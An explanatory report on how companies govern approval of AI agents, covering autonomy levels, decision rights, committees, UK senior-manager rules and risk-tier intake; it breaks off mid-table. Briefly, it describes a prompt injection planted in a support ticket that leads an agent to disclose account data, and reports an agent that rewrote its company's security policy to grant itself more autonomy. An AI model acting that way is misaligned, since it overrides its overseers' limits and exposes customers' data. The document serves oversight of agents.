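# Who approves AI agents inside companies: governance of the decision to deploy autonomous agents

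## What a company decides when it deploys an agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, payment systems or email. When a customer complains, an agent with the right tools can look up the account, refund the charge and email the customer, while a chatbot can only write an answer. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer enquiries and automate office work. Because an agent can change records and send messages in the company's name, someone in the company has to approve its use beforehand. This deployment approval allows a given agent to run on live systems for a stated purpose and within stated limits.

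### The parts of an agent

Definitions of an agent differ, but most describe a system that can plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) uses these shared features as the starting point for its guidance to companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which produces text (including plans and commands to other software) in response to text. Developers give it instructions, which set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language, and memory, which holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools connect it to other software, and permissions determine what each tool can do there. For example, an agent with read permission on a customer database can retrieve an address, but it needs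 write permission to change one. Many systems divide a job among several agents. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses "orchestration" for the arrangement that determines which agents act, in what order, and what information each receives.

IMDA separates the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to reach its goal. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, so it has little power and a great deal of autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback is the opposite case. Someone who is uneasy about a proposed agent can therefore limit either one, by taking away a permission or by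 requiring a person's consent.

### A task from instruction to action

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a response, checks it against a policy and sends it. Suppose the ticket is about a double charge. The software around the model gives it an instruction to resolve the ticket and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to open the ticket. If the agent's permissions allow it, the software opens the ticket and adds the text to the model's next input. The model then requests the account record, finds two identical payments, drafts an apology, runs the draft through the policy check and calls the email tool, which is the only step that reaches anyone outside the company.

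The model chooses each step in that sequence based on earlier results rather than following a script, so another run on the same ticket might begin with the customer's order history, or skip the policy check unless the software forces it. Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence an execution path, and report paths from a handful of steps to thousands. What the agent reads also affects its later steps. If an attacker has planted instructions in the ticket, the agent may follow them and disclose account data, even though retrieving a ticket and answering a query are both part of its intended work.

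### Four autonomy levels

An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do without a person. Han distinguishes four levels and applies them to several kinds of financial work. In lending, the levels are as follows.

| Autonomy level | What the agent does with a loan application | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves the applicant's credit data | Assesses the application and decides |
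| Recommend | Proposes loan terms | Decides, and issues any offer |
| Act with approval | Issues the terms once a person has approved them | Approves or rejects each offer |
| Act autonomously | Approves, refuses or prices the loan | Monitors, and reviews decisions afterwards |

The bank can use the same model in all four rows, but how much it must be able to prove differs. When the agent only summarises a file, a human reviewer makes the lending decision and can account for it. Han points out that when the agent is allowed to refuse the loan, the bank must be able to support a later explanation, audit and review of the refusal.

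The largest practical step is probably from recommending to acting with approval. An agent that recommends doesn't need the power to issue an offer, but one that acts with approval already has it. Only the approval step restrains that agent, and its effectiveness depends on how the company has built it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding system to instructions in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

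Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, narrow task. So good test results alone don't justify a higher level of autonomy, and a company can approve an agent at a lower level than its developers asked for.

Other scales are in use, and the same level number can mean different things on different scales. Feng and colleagues have five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts those five levels, while IMDA draws on the same work for four degrees of human involvement. Labels can also differ in meaning. In one of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026)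 collects, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", which works only when a person calls on it. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, at level 3, and the agent takes the initiative. A policy that lets agents run "up to level 3" is therefore unclear unless it names the scale.

### Three decisions that companies confuse

A company makes three kinds of decisions before an agent acts, often in different departments and months apart. It buys or builds a model. It approves the deployment of a particular agent that uses the model. While the agent runs, an employee may approve or reject individual actions, such as a refund.

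When a company buys or builds a model, it decides whether the technology is good enough in general and whether the supplier is acceptable. That decision doesn't cover what the model may do inside the company, since the same model can power both a drafting assistant and an agent that refuses loans. Han describes authority that firms grant once, based on accuracy figures from when they took on the supplier. In such a firm, the purchase replaces the deployment approval.

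The opposite mistake is to rely on a person's consent to each action. Practitioners distinguish a human "in the loop", who reviews an action before it takes effect, from one "on the loop", who monitors the agent and can intervene. Both terms appear in a framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, wrote for its examiners in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework; "super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI. Kaptein and colleagues think human approval is valuable but narrow, because the reviewer judges only whether one specific action is acceptable when the agent proposes it. A credit officer who approves an offer may have no way of seeing that the agent consulted a forbidden data source three steps earlier. Approving single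 actions also doesn't show whether the number of requests is manageable, or whether a reviewer with a lot of text to read and little time is exercising any judgement.

When a company approves an agent for deployment, it decides which actions will need a person's consent. Dayos, a Singapore automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, decided this before its agent for internal IT requests went live. The agent handles password resets without an engineer. It can diagnose a failed connection between two systems and propose a repair, but a qualified engineer must sign off before anything runs. It has no role in security changes. An engineer who approves a repair works within these limits and cannot widen them.

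### Who takes part

Several parts of a company have a say in approving a deployment, and most large firms use the three lines model to describe how they divide the work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, maintains the model and published the current version on July 8, 2026, as one of its *Statements of Position*. In the first line, management owns the risks and runs the processes and controls. The second line provides specialist expertise, monitoring and challenge. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance on the work of the other two, and the board oversees all three.

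| Part of the company | What it does about agents | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Board and its committees | Sets how much risk the company will take and oversees management | None |
| Executives | Turn that into policy, and answer to the board for the result | Mostly first |
| Business unit | Proposes the agent, runs it and bears its risks | First |
| Security | Protects systems and data from attack and misuse | First and second |
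| Legal | Advises on legal duties, contracts and liability | First and second |
| Compliance | Checks that the company follows laws, regulations and its own rules | Second |
| Model risk management | In banks, inventories, validates and monitors the models they rely on | Second |
| Internal audit | Tests whether the whole arrangement works, the approval process included | Third |

Security, legal, compliance and model risk management are control functions, departments that check the business instead of running it. Model risk management exists mainly in banks and developed around SR 11-7, US guidance that asked banks to have independent people test and challenge their models. Inside the business unit, the use-case owner is the named manager who answers for what an agent does. PwC Singapore has one for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. According to IMDA's case study,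 this owner confirms that the use serves a legitimate business need and remains accountable for human oversight, while a technology risk team advises on controls and a development team builds and monitors the system.

The lines describe roles, so one department can belong to two of them. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, observes that information security designs and operates controls, which is first-line work, and also advises on and challenges other people's controls, which is second-line work. A security team that built an agent's access controls is therefore poorly placed to be their only reviewer. A lawyer who negotiates the contract with a model supplier and then reviews whether the resulting agent is lawful also works in both lines. Marks, a long-standing critic of the Three Lines Model, doubts that its 2026 wording changes any decision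 a board would make.

In the 2020 version of the Three Lines Model, the IIA described second-line roles as part of management's responsibilities and therefore never fully independent of management, whatever the reporting lines. Internal audit is independent, but it must stay out of management's decisions to remain so. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) confirms that the current version keeps this restriction. An audit department can advise on how a company approves its agents, but if it votes on whether to approve a particular agent, it can no longer give independent assurance about that approval.

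### Why existing sign-offs fit badly

Companies already have two procedures that seem suitable for approving agents. In an ordinary software release, a team tests a version, a manager signs it off, and that version runs unchanged until the next one. In a one-off model approval, specialists measure a model's accuracy on sample cases and accept it for use. Both procedures rest on the assumption that the system in use will be the one the company tested.

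An agent's behaviour can vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. Han ran 32 constructed financial cases repeatedly through a small language model on a local machine. The verdicts never varied when the setting that governs randomness was fixed at zero. When that setting and the random seed were both left free, a single agent gave its most common verdict on a case in 83% of runs on average, and a chain of ten agents did so in 74%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a much stronger commercial model, departed from its usual verdict only once in 960 runs, when a single missed payment led it to refer a clear credit approval. Han treats that departure as a counterexample to the idea that decisions will always repeat, and does not estimate an error rate from it.

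These cases were short and had a fixed set of possible verdicts, and agents can reach the same verdict through different steps. In another of Han's tests with ten agents on the small model, the recorded steps differed between runs in all 32 cases, but the final verdict differed in only 25. Different steps might not matter for a system that only returns an answer. But an agent's steps include actions on live systems, and a tester who checks only final answers will miss them.

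A company that rents its model also does not control when the supplier updates or withdraws it. When Han ran the same cases through successive releases of Claude Opus, some of the verdicts changed. Approving a model also does not cover how the company uses it. With the small model and randomness switched off, a single agent gave the same verdicts every time, and so did a chain of ten agents, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Han's choice of roles for the ten agents partly explains the direction of the difference. Even so, a developer who rearranges the agents that run on an approved model may in effect change the lending policy.

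Model approval mostly measures accuracy, which doesn't reflect what an agent is permitted to do. In an example the OCC gives its examiners, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. In that case, a review that concentrated on the more advanced technology would focus on the less risky system.

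Checking permissions one at a time is not enough either. Kaptein and colleagues note that reading from a database is innocuous, but reading from it and then emailing someone outside the company may be a leak. An agent with both permissions could do this, and ordinary access controls generally don't take its earlier actions into account. The problem can also span two agents. In a financial firm that must keep its advisers' confidential deal information away from its traders, an advisory agent might read about a pending deal and then hand a task to a trading agent. Each agent would stay within its own permissions, so a reviewer who approved them separately would have found nothing wrong.

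## Who holds the authority to approve

A company that says its AI committee "approves" agents might mean that the committee discusses them, can refuse them, or is accountable for them afterwards. Different people can hold these powers, so approval is easier to judge when it is divided into six rights: to propose an agent, be consulted about it, block it, approve it, accept the remaining risk, and stop it.

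### Six rights in one approval

The use-case owner normally submits a proposal describing the agent's purpose, tools, permissions and autonomy level. Other departments then review it, with either a right to be consulted or a right to block. Suppose security objects to the agent's access to the payments system. If the head of the business unit can go ahead anyway, security has only a right to be consulted. It has a right to block if the agent stays off until security withdraws the objection or a more senior executive overrules it. The company's policy has to name that executive, who should preferably not be the agent's sponsor.

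Whoever approves an agent gives it permission to run. Accepting the residual risk, meaning the risk left after controls, is a further step, even when the same person does both. An agent that refunds duplicate charges, for example, might be limited to $100 per refund and 200 refunds a day. Testing makes wrong refunds rarer, but the agent could still pay out $20,000 in error on its worst day. The person who accepts this risk confirms that they know the figure and will answer for the loss. They need a budget that can absorb it, and a larger exposure should go to someone more senior. Security or compliance staff shouldn't accept the risk for the business, since they would later have to challenge their own decision. Nobody in the company can accept a breach of the law, because an executive's signature doesn't make an unlawful refusal of credit lawful.

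Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that authority over a high-impact action belongs with the organisation that authorises it and bears the legal, operational and commercial consequences, rather than with its model supplier. A supplier may understand the model best, but it doesn't know the customer's contracts, local regulations or internal approval chain. Wang warns that supplier control over such actions would be "authority without consequence", but would still let suppliers decide whether a new model is safe to release at all. Most of the public frameworks Wang compares also favour giving authority to the deploying organisation, though the EU's leans towards suppliers. The paper also promotes Wang's own system for recording agent actions, and it doesn't test whether companies that follow the principle have fewer failures. The same reasoning suggests that, inside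 a company, the business unit that would bear a loss should be the one to accept the risk.

Stopping an agent should be easier than approving or restarting it. Several people have to agree before the agent starts, but one person on duty should be able to stop it without calling a meeting, because it can keep acting while people deliberate. Restarting it requires a new decision by whoever approved it.

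### The rights applied to two agents

The table below illustrates one way to divide the rights for the refund agent and for a bank's autonomous consumer lending agent. No regulator prescribes this division. A proposal's risk tier sets how much review it gets and who may approve it. A company would probably put the refund agent in a medium risk tier and the lending agent in a high one.

| Right | Refund agent, medium risk | Lending agent, high risk |
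|---|---|---|
| Propose | Customer service manager, as use-case owner | Consumer lending manager, as use-case owner |
| Be consulted | Legal, finance and the staff who handle complaints | Finance, and the credit officers whose work will change |
| Block | Security and compliance | Security, legal, compliance and model risk management |
| Approve | Head of customer operations | Executive in charge of lending, after a cross-functional committee has reviewed the proposal |
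| Accept residual risk | Head of customer operations, up to a fixed daily loss | Executive in charge of lending, within limits set by the board; above them, the chief executive, who informs the board |
| Stop | Any shift supervisor, or security | Any duty manager in lending, or any function that can block |

The company can usually correct a wrong refund, and the caps limit the loss. An applicant whom the lending agent wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake, and the harm falls on the applicant rather than the bank, so a business budget is a poor measure of it. These differences justify letting more departments block the lending agent and requiring a more senior signature. Internal audit holds none of the six rights for either agent, because it has to test the process later.

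### A central committee

Companies have no settled model for who should hold the authority to approve AI agents. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) found no clear best practice for organising an AI governance team, or for deciding whether it should be a separate team.

Companies commonly give this authority to one committee with members from IT, security, legal, compliance and the business. According to Deloitte, companies that succeed with agents have cross-functional structures like this to set policy, monitor performance and handle escalations. The committee sees every proposal, so it can apply one standard and notice when two agents would interfere with each other.

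Its members can also catch different errors. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes that companies measure how far their written decision rights differ from what people actually do. Before anyone could use the result to set an agent's permissions, a business manager would have to confirm that the written policy is current, an engineer that the logs behind the measurement are complete, and someone from compliance, audit or risk that the intended use is proportionate to the stakes. Shariff, an independent researcher, has not yet tested the proposal.

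The main drawback of a committee is delay. One that meets every two weeks and can properly review five proposals per meeting gets through 130 a year. A large company may have more agents than that to review, plus changes to existing ones. Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) warns that employees turn to unsanctioned AI tools to get around slow approvals, so a slow committee can leave the company with agents that nobody has reviewed.

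Critics also object that committees diffuse responsibility, since each member can later blame the others. Company directors seem to share the worry. In a survey by Pearl Meyer, an adviser on executive pay and leadership, 45% of directors but only 22% of top executives put clear executive ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in being ready for AI (Gerut, 2026, *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*). Peter Thies, a co-author of the survey report, says executives worry less about ownership because many of them are involved with AI, but to directors the same arrangement looks as if nobody is in charge.

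Both groups have a point, because a company can share the work of reviewing proposals without sharing accountability for the decision. A committee can review and block proposals while one named executive approves them, and the company can record who objected and why. The case against committees is much stronger when the committee approves by consensus and records only who attended.

### Committees for regions or business lines

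A company can instead give each region or business line its own committee. Wang's case against distant suppliers also applies to a distant head office. People close to the work know the local rules, contracts and customers, and can tell apart actions that look alike in a software log. In a business-line committee, the manager who will answer for the agent also takes part in the decision.

The drawback of local committees is that their standards diverge. A team whose proposal fails in one region may try another, and an agent approved under the looser standard may then serve customers everywhere. Agents also cross internal boundaries. KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) cites a survey in which 73% of organisations used agents to automate workflows that span several functions. Separate committees for a financial firm's advisory and trading businesses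 could each approve an agent without noticing that the two agents together could leak information between the businesses. Local committees therefore need a shared minimum standard and a rule that sends any agent working across their boundaries to a central body.

### A single accountable executive

Dayaratna (2026), in *The Chief AI Officer*, argues for one executive accountable for AI strategy, outcomes, risk and scale. The research firm IDC produced the work for Microsoft, which sells a platform for building and governing agents. In an August 2025 IDC survey of 894 respondents, 13% said that AI initiatives ran uncoordinated across their business lines and functions, the problem this executive would solve. One person can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to ask. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) places less importance on the executive's title, which could be chief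 AI officer, chief strategy officer or chief operating officer, provided that someone is accountable.

Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) objects to having one executive both approve AI and answer for its failures without any outside check. That executive has a reason to see their own decision as low-risk, and no other function can challenge it. Schellman would keep one leader ultimately accountable but require contributions from security, legal, compliance, procurement and the business units that use the tools. Schellman sells AI assessments, so it benefits if companies want more checking.

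This seems to conflict with Wang's principle that whoever bears the consequences should decide. The conflict arises partly because an executive gets credit for a launch at once, while a failure may come much later, perhaps after they have changed jobs. It makes sense to let the person who will answer for the agent approve it, as long as the people who can block it don't report to that person.

### Authority delegated to teams on a controlled platform

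Under the last arrangement, nobody reviews most agents individually. A central team builds a platform with approved models, a fixed set of tools, spending limits and automatic logging. Any team may deploy an agent that stays within the platform's limits, and a proposal that needs more goes to a committee. Brooke Johnson, Ivanti's chief legal counsel, calls this "guardrail-based governance" and recommends it because teams can deploy without case-by-case approval. In Ivanti's example, AI could restart failed services or apply routine software patches, but a human would have to validate a system-wide configuration change.

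The platform removes the main reason for avoiding the approval process, and software enforces limits more reliably than a policy document does. In Ivanti's survey, only 24% of employees at companies with AI policies said that people follow them very consistently. Ivanti sells IT management software, so it has an interest in controls built into platforms. A technical weakness of the arrangement is that permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The designers have to rule out such combinations in advance and can only exclude the ones they think of.

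Delegation doesn't remove the approval decision. The central team makes it once, for a whole class of agents, when it sets the limits.

### The power to configure

Shariff argues that this kind of authority mostly escapes scrutiny, borrowing sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the formal right to give a command and the likelihood that people will obey it. Employees have their own interests, so they may not carry out an order as given. An agent, Shariff says, has no such interests and pursues the objective in its configuration. Shariff concludes that this makes agents perfect instruments, not neutral ones, for whoever sets their objective, their permitted actions and the data they check to determine what they may do. Those choices are often split among engineers, buyers and suppliers' default settings, and a company's records of who may decide what rarely cover them.

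For example, a committee might approve the refund agent with a $100 limit, and an administrator might later raise it to $1,000. The administrator has then made a larger decision than the committee did, perhaps without realising it. Shariff recommends that companies record who controls such settings and place that control under independent oversight by a board risk committee, internal audit or an outside firm.

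The premise is too strong, because agents vary from run to run and planted text can redirect them, so no agent is a perfect instrument of the person who configures it. Humans may not even keep control of the configuration. Okoone's *Organizations face a major AI governance gap* relates a case, described in 2026 by George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, in which an agent at a very large US company rewrote the company's security policy to give itself more autonomy and passed every credential check. Shariff's recommendation still holds, because the settings determine how much damage an agent can do, whether or not it behaves as its designers intended.

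### The UK rule on senior managers

In British financial services, the law limits how far a firm can spread responsibility. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) approves named people for senior functions. According to Curvestone, each has a statement of responsibilities, must take reasonable steps to prevent regulatory breaches in their area, and is bound by enforceable conduct rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or end a breach, so a breach alone isn't grounds for action.

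The regulators considered creating a separate responsibility for AI but decided against it. As a result, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, the senior manager accountable for a business area is also accountable for the AI in it, even if nobody has told them so. For example, the manager accountable for retail lending is also accountable for the AI that makes lending decisions.

The FCA says it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to understand the AI in their area, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). It was responding to some in the industry who object that holding managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome. How well managers must understand the AI is less clear. According to Ropes & Gray, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see" approach and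 asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers.

The FCA has since published two documents. *AI in financial services* (2026), released on October 19, collects examples of good and poor practice. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm, says he thinks it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), released on November 24, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that obligations for their agents remain with the business and its senior managers.

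A British bank can still use a central AI committee, and a manager who has taken its advice may find it easier to show that they took reasonable steps. But the committee's vote doesn't relieve the manager of responsibility. The bank should give the manager the right to refuse an agent in their area and to stop it, so that they don't have to answer for something they could not prevent. A bill before Parliament would repeal detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and provide for firms to notify the FCA of senior appointments that now need its prior approval, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

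### What reaches the board

A board sets how much risk the company will take, which determines how much residual risk executives may accept on their own. It rarely needs to decide on an individual agent, but it should hear about proposals that exceed those limits, serious incidents, and cases in which an executive overruled a department that had blocked an agent. PwC recommends that boards check that management has defined where human judgement is essential and when a person must approve, review or override an agent's work.

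In PwC's division of the work, the full board normally oversees AI strategy. The audit committee covers AI in the company's general risk process, model governance, and AI in financial reporting and compliance. The compensation committee handles the effects on staff, pay and incentives, and the nominating and governance committee handles directors' skills and what the company tells investors. Approvals of agents would mostly fall to the audit committee, or to the risk committee where a board has one, as large banks do. A technology committee could also take them, but PwC reports that only 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 15% in 2021.

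Boards seem quicker to fund AI than to supervise it. The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that three in four boards had approved major AI investments, while 52% had set clear expectations for governance and 54% had made AI part of their regular oversight, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. In Schellman's research, 54% of organisations reported regularly to the board or an equivalent body on AI governance, but only 36% of boards regularly discussed AI from outside suppliers. Many companies rent the models behind their agents, so boards that don't regularly discuss suppliers' AI miss much of what they would need to know.

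### What surveys show

Several surveys cover who is in charge of AI or how well companies govern it. Two are from the consulting firm McKinsey. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scores companies' practices on a four-level scale. The other is McKinsey's general AI survey of 2025, and Board Agenda reported its figure on chief executives.

| Source | Who answered | Main finding | Sponsor's business |
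|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries; published January 2026 | 21% have a mature governance model for agents | Consulting and audit |
| Ivanti | 1,500 IT professionals in six countries, February–March 2026 | 85% say every agent and AI workflow has a named owner; 42% say accountability is clear | IT management software |
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations, December 2025–January 2026 | Average score of 2.6 with a clear owner for responsible AI, 1.8 without one | Consulting |
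| Board Agenda, on McKinsey | 1,491 participants in 101 nations; published 2025 | 28% of those whose organisations use AI say the chief executive oversees AI governance | Consulting |
| Schellman | Sample size not stated; published August 2026 | 42% leave AI purchasing and adoption to the chief information officer or head of IT, 10% to the chief executive | Compliance assessments |
| Gerut, on Pearl Meyer | 108 directors and executives, February–March 2026 | 90% of directors say top executives and their direct reports lead on AI; executives name the top team (32%), business leaders (27%), the level below the top team (22%) or heads of functions (17%) | Advice on pay and leadership |
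| Fuelle and Sentinella | More than 670 people in 45 countries, spring 2024 | Half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams | Professional association (IAPP) and AI governance software (Credo AI) |

The 28% figure for chief executives comes from a question about overseeing governance and the 10% figure from one about buying and adopting tools, so the two don't conflict. Neither question was about approving agents. The 28% figure also predates much of the growth in agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at large companies were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

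Deloitte's 21% figure refers to mature governance, which includes clear boundaries between what agents decide alone and what needs human approval, real-time monitoring, and records of the full chain of an agent's actions. A company could have all of these and still let the wrong person approve its agents. McKinsey's comparison is a correlation, and it is probably partly circular because governance is one of the things McKinsey scores. McKinsey also lists internal audit as a possible owner of responsible AI, but an audit team that owns the programme can't independently assess it.

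All the surveys rely on what people say about their own companies, and the answers depend on who is asked. Every director in the Pearl Meyer survey thought the senior team worked as a cohesive unit, but a third of the top executives disagreed. Nobody checked the answers against actual approvals or counted how often a reviewer had blocked an agent. Most of the sponsors sell products or advice to fix the problems they report. The surveys are reasonable evidence that companies divide authority in many ways and that their staff often find the division unclear, but they can't show which of the four arrangements prevents the most harm.

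### Owners on paper

Ivanti's two figures support the common objection that naming an owner for every agent may mean little. Okoone, a technology consultancy, asks whether the owner can see what the agent is doing, stop it and explain its decisions. If not, the ownership exists only in documents. A customer service manager may be the registered owner of the refund agent but be unable to see its logs or suspend its permissions, and have no authority over the engineers who can.

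Defenders of named ownership can reply that a name is still a necessary start, because without one nobody knows whom to call. The UK regime also attaches a legal duty to the name, which gives the manager a motive to find out what an agent is doing but not the means. KPMG advises that, before companies widen an agent's scope, they settle who sets its boundaries, who validates its results and who intervenes. The share of organisations in its survey that require human validation of agents' outputs rose from 22% in early 2025 to 63% a year later. Validation is a different safeguard from ownership, because an employee who checks outputs may have no power to switch the agent off.

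The owner doesn't need to be an engineer, but must be able to reach someone who can intervene at any hour the agent runs. Before granting approval, a company can test this by asking the named owner to open the record of a trial run, explain one of the agent's actions and have the agent stopped, and by measuring how long that takes. If an agent issues 200 refunds spread evenly over an eight-hour day, a two-hour delay in stopping it would let through another 50.

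## Sorting proposals by risk and routing them to the right reviewer

A large company may receive hundreds of proposals for agents in a year, and most of them don't need committee review. During intake, the company collects the facts about each proposed agent, assigns it a risk tier and sends the proposal to the right reviewers. An agent that summarises meetings might clear intake in an hour, while one that moves money should get much closer review.

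In a hypothetical case, a bank wants an agent to settle disputed card charges. The agent would handle 2,000 disputes a day and could credit the customer up to $500 on each, so it could pay out up to $1 million a day. That is fifty times as much as the customer service agent in the earlier example, which could refund at most $20,000 a day.

### Intake step by step

The use-case owner first fills in a form. In *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, an article from the consulting firm BCG, Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026) recommend a short online form in which every question relates to a specific risk. "Can the agent post a credit without an employee doing anything?" is a better question than "Is this agent high-risk?", because someone else can check the answer. The form should also establish whether the job needs an agent at all, since IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks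 better. For example, ordinary software can often find and refund a duplicate card charge.

The proposal then gets an entry in the agent inventory, the company's list of all its agents. The entry should come before approval, with a status such as "proposed", to make it harder for a team to resubmit a refused agent under a new name. The owner and the developers also complete an agent card, a short description of what the agent is for, what it can do and who is responsible for it.

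A central governance team uses the card to assign the proposal's risk tier. The owner can suggest a tier but shouldn't make the final decision, since a lower-risk tier means less work for them. The tier determines which functions review the proposal, which of them can block it, and who approves it.

The outcome of a risk review has to be enforced after the review is over. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank whose AI committee recorded each approved use's risk tier, the controls required for that tier, and who could approve later changes to the model. The bank built these requirements into its credit-approval process and software, so relationship managers could not skip a validation step. Both the business and the risk function had to approve any exception.

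### Inventories and agent cards

Keeping an inventory of AI systems is standard advice. The US standards agency NIST includes an inventory in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and says the resources given to it should reflect the organisation's risk priorities. Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on October 7, 2026. They take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), and cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* says an inventory entry under the MAS draft would include the system's purpose, data, dependencies, risk rating, validation status and responsible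 people.

A proposal for an agent needs more detail, because an agent's risk depends so much on what it can do. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Nearly all thought a company first needs an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The interviewees also wanted agent cards that list each agent's owner, developer, tools, connected agents, expected behaviour and autonomy level, and that include evidence that the agent has no more access than its task requires.

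Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. Of these, 80.2% rated automated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave audit trails the same rating. The reported results don't cover inventories or cards, so the support for those comes from the ten interviews. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's governance experts for shaping the work. The findings are useful evidence of what some practitioners want, but they don't show whether cards prevent harm.

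The table below is a card for the bank's refund agent, with a way to check each entry.

| Field | Entry | How the governance team can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of card disputes | Ask the owner to confirm, and to stop a trial run |
| Purpose | Settle disputed card charges of up to $500 | Compare it with the agent's instructions and tools |
| Tools | Transaction search, dispute file, credit posting, customer email | Read the list from the agent platform |
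| Permissions | Read the records of the customer in the dispute; post credits up to $500 | Read them from the access-control system |
| Autonomy level | Act with approval | Withhold approval in a test and see whether the credit goes through |
| Volume | Up to 2,000 disputes a day | Look for a limit set in software |

Elsayed and Jones recommend that governance software generate such cards from the platforms that run the agents. Their employer sells this kind of software, but the advice is sound. A card that someone types once will soon be out of date, and its author may have an interest in making the agent look harmless.

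An inventory built from proposals misses any agent that nobody proposed. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 business leaders commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. IMDA's advice to issue all agent identities and permissions from one central system would help, because a company could then require teams to register an agent before it gets credentials for company systems. This would still miss agents that use an employee's own password or run entirely on an outside service.

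### What raises the risk tier

Six factors matter most in choosing a tier: consequence, reversibility, autonomy, data sensitivity, the reach of the agent's permissions, and volume. Consequence is how much harm a mistake can do, and to whom. Reversibility is whether the company can undo the mistake. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the company. An action can also be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract.

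More autonomy makes errors more likely, since an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one following a set procedure. Data sensitivity matters more when the agent has a lasting memory, because it can carry confidential details from one session into another. The reach of an agent's permissions depends on whether it can only read data or also change it, and whether it has a few defined tools or can operate a whole computer. Some agents inherit all of their creator's access, so they may have more access than the form suggests.

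IMDA divides its longer list into factors that affect the impact of a failure and factors that affect its likelihood. The list also includes the complexity of the task, the number of interacting agents, exposure to untrusted outside data, and how much the company can see of a supplier-run agent. It has no separate entry for volume, although IMDA warns elsewhere that agents can act too fast for people to intervene.

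Risk criteria written for models need adjusting for agents. The global bank that Lanzolla and colleagues describe set its tiers by customer impact, regulatory impact, data sensitivity and model type. Those criteria are reasonable for a model that scores loan applications, but they leave out what an agent is permitted to do. The MAS draft used the broader criteria of impact, complexity and reliance on the AI, but a bank would still have to translate these into questions about an agent's tools and permissions.

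### Why adding up scores can mislead

Many companies would naturally score each factor and add up the scores. Suppose a company scores each of the six factors from 1 to 3 and treats a total of 6 to 9 as low risk, 10 to 14 as medium and 15 to 18 as high. It then scores two agents. The first wires one large payment a day to a supplier after an employee approves it. The second summarises every meeting in the company without being asked.

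| Factor | Payment agent | Meeting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 3 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversing | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 3 |
| Data sensitivity | 1 | 2 |
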